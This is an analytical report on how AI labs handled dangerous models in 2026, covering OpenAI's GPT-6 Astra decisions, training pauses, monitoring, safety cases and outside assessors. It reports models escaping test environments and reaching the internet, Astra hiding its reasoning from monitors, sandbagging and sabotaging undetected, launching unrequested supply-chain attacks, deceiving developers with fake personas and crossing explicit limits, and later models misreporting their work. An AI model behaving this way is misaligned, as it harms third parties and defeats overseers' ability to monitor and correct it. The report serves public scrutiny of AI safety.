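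Outside testers may also be unable to check a company's fix for a problem they found, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released earlier in the year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a jailbreak that defeated the model's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the new protections worked.

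METR later studied Anthropic for much longer, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI. Anthropic staff had estimated in a poll that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

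This can be reconciled with the September card. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of double. METR also included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Still, the range extends well past double, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

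Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Neither METR study tested whether the models were aligned, so the public depends mainly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence of alignment. Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour, which covers nearly 2,000 simulated situations. It tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than two earlier models, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). But Anthropic reported signs that the model often suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The company said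 nobody yet knows how to build tests that catch every failure before release.

Models' behavior outside the planned tests has already changed one of these assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, said the company had judged the alignment risk from its most capable public model to be "very low" and that Opus 5 raised no new concerns. By its card of 1 September, after disclosing security incidents involving its models, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". It gave no probability for either rating, so nobody can calculate how much its estimate changed.

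## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was then preparing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the attack. By the end of September, the company had paused training twice, released Astra and shelved the next version.

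OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

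| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cyber ability |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It classes Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with limits on the most advanced cyber uses |
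| 20 September | Another model reaches the internet during training |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the escape and pauses work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | It confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | It publishes proposals for safer training, including safety cases |
| 16 November | It names four outside groups that will assess its work from inside |

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

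OpenAI made its first announcement after only a few days of testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that recent evaluations and expert assessments had led it to this conclusion the night before. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. It did so without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue.

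The firmer conclusion took another 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

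Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file that Astra had written, the attack escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

The claim that a model can carry out an attack is fairly easy to validate, because a working attack demonstrates it. To release Astra, OpenAI had to defend the much harder claim that the model would not do serious harm once thousands of people were using it.

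### The first pause and what it missed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI based the pause mainly on the attack itself, which had shown that its test environments could not contain its models.

Besides pausing the training run, OpenAI halted research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said the new standards had caused significant costs and delays.

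OpenAI also required automated monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. If the alert concerned a serious breach and staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was false, OpenAI expected them to stop the work. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, saying it had put the new safety and security requirements in place. It announced the restart four days later in "Path to Astra". The company had tested the new defences by attacking them itself, and it did not name anyone outside the company who had checked them before the restart.

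On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training that was supposed to be offline asked an outside chatbot about a research question. It did so through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI has not said whether the model was part of the restarted run.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The alert easily met the August target, but it was of limited use because the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

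OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and making further attempts to break them. It also decided to retrain the escaped model from scratch. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order and does not rely on each research project having its own switch.

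The second pause evidently did not cover customers' use of Astra. On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI updated Astra's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack somebody, or Astra might do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

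OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against criminals, starting with the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 91.5% chance of failing, there would be only a 41% chance that ten in a row would all fail. Any attempt the model did not refuse would have to be stopped by the other layers, which included classifiers that look for misuse, closer monitoring of risky accounts, and limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of approved testers.

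For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, so that a model could try to cheat by breaking into them. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

A score of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If OpenAI ran 100, for example, a model that cheated 3% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of scoring zero. Astra would also do far more than 100 difficult tasks a day after release.

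OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks in a simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but that it had become harder to monitor. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while working on an answer, and less likely to put anything incriminating in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

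This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. Suppose the monitors used to catch 80% of serious misbehaviour and now caught 40%. The number of flags would halve even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Nothing suggests that detection fell that far, and monitors can look at a model's actions as well as its notes. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as its second line of defence, and its own tests showed that monitoring was weaker than it had been for Sol.

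OpenAI answered that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to, and that other tests showed it was less likely than Sol to break security rules. This argument is reasonable if the tests are accurate. However, a model that recognises a test can behave well to pass it and leave the reason out of its notes, so a single ability could defeat both the tests and the monitors.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company explained which tests it had built after training the model and how the Hugging Face test related to that training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This qualification was right, but people who decided to use Astra before the revision did not have it.

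### What the UK AI Security Institute found

OpenAI let outsiders test Astra before release. The security firm Gray Swan worked with the company on prompt injections, other outsiders tried to find jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated computer networks. But testing a model is much narrower than reviewing the whole argument for releasing it, and the public first saw that argument in the system card on release day.

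The institute's results became public in late September. It had looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra carried one out without being asked in 29.2% of the runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, compared with 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5, an older model that the institute tested less, carried out none.

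Astra sometimes invented people to deceive software developers, commented from fake accounts and tried to slip malicious code into shared software. In some runs it attacked targets after being told explicitly that anything not on a list was off limits. It sometimes noted that an action was outside its limits but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had specifically forbidden it.

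In OpenAI's test, Sol broke the rules more than half the time and Astra never did, but in the institute's test, Astra broke them more than four times as often as Sol. Both organizations tested the models without the usual cyber safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference.

Skill may explain part of this. The institute counted completed attacks, whereas OpenAI counted attempts, and Sol may have tried some attacks that it was not good enough to finish. Training may also have led Astra to avoid the kind of break-in that embarrassed OpenAI in July, but not to respect limits in general. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which the institute acknowledged could have affected its behaviour. The institute still counted these runs as failures to follow instructions.

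The institute's findings show that OpenAI's test poorly predicted how Astra would behave in a different test, and OpenAI's argument for release depended on this kind of prediction. The findings do not show that Astra was unsafe to release with its safeguards on. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew the results before 3 September.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because of internal tests.

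The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, based on a *Wall Street Journal* account, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. OpenAI did not say which two. The model did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the limits of its task without asking, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

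Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting back to the user. Jain also said the new model was less "lazy", meaning that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that this persistence also made a model more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

In this case a safety analysis did delay a release, and no known accident with the new model had forced the decision. The model that escaped on 20 September was a different one. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its developer conference, where it had launched products in the past, as Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Any pressure the conference may have created to release the model did not prevent the delay.

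OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that model's system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Without published scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

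Mowshowitz adds that the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. He argues that similar scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. The UK institute and the security firm Irregular assessed the newer model's cyber skills, and other outside groups assessed its knowledge of biology.

### What is known about the dates

OpenAI set all of Astra's dates itself and moved several of them. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to work on safeguards.

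OpenAI had been preparing safeguards since at least 7 August, so the two days between the Critical classification and the release do not by themselves show that it acted under pressure. No public evidence about Astra is comparable to the sworn testimony that Challenger investigators had about what managers said on the night before the launch.

California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a loss of control. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit and do not show that anyone rushed the decision to release Astra. The case may bring out internal messages that would settle the question.

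### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

The day after the GPT-6.1 announcement, OpenAI published recommended practices for training, which include working towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other dangerous industries have long used these structured arguments. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to state each claim and give the evidence for it.

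The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposal under three headings:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should check training tasks with both AI agents and people. They should track how often the model recognises a test and stop if this passes a set limit. The automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that earns marks for its notes may learn to hide things in them.
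- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly use versions of the model to attack the systems that hold it, and fix whatever gaps they find. They should store records of its actions where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should call a person and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

The last item addresses what had gone wrong nine days earlier, when the alarm worked and the automatic pause did not.

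The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not what happens once staff or customers start using a model. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had already introduced. It also said that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

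A safety case makes gaps easier to see than a system card does, though a sceptic could object that the two are not very different when the company writes and judges its own safety case. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, has agreed to examine four claims: that training did not encourage a model to work secretly against its developers, that tough tests do not make it do so, that it has not tried to during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. Astra has become better at hiding its reasoning, which gives readers a reason to question the fourth claim.

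### Who can delay a model

The bodies that oversee AI companies have different powers. Some can only give advice, some can examine a company's work and publish what they find, and a few can stop a release.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Leadership can reject its recommendations |
| OpenAI's leadership | Stop training or release | Has a commercial interest in going ahead |
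| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee, and delay a release | Depends on what the company tells it |
| Staff who answer alarms | Stop a single run | Only for a suspected breach |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test and advise | Cannot block a release |
| Embedded assessors | Examine and publish | Limited access, no veto |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Examine | An audit does not itself halt a model |
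| European Commission | Have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU | Mainly reaches models already on the market |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and the board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In November 2026, though, the company wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. It is not public which of these people decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether anyone disagreed.

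A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change has some logic, since a pause by one company may let a less careful one get ahead. But it makes the decision to stop depend on what competitors are doing as well as on how dangerous the model is.

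The embedded assessors are the main new outside check. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

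The assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

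The rules on publication matter at least as much. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo can therefore report an unfavourable finding, but may not be able to publish all the evidence for it.

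OpenAI said the scheme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other technology companies signed in September. The accord includes independent assessments of safety controls, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), but Congress had not passed them.

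The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that don't comply. These powers can stop a release, but they are much less useful against a dangerous training run in California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company follows the EU law and a similar Californian one, applies to released models and to some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight.

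The US government has delayed models without such a law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess what the model could do. It had already directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. OpenAI complied, then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.
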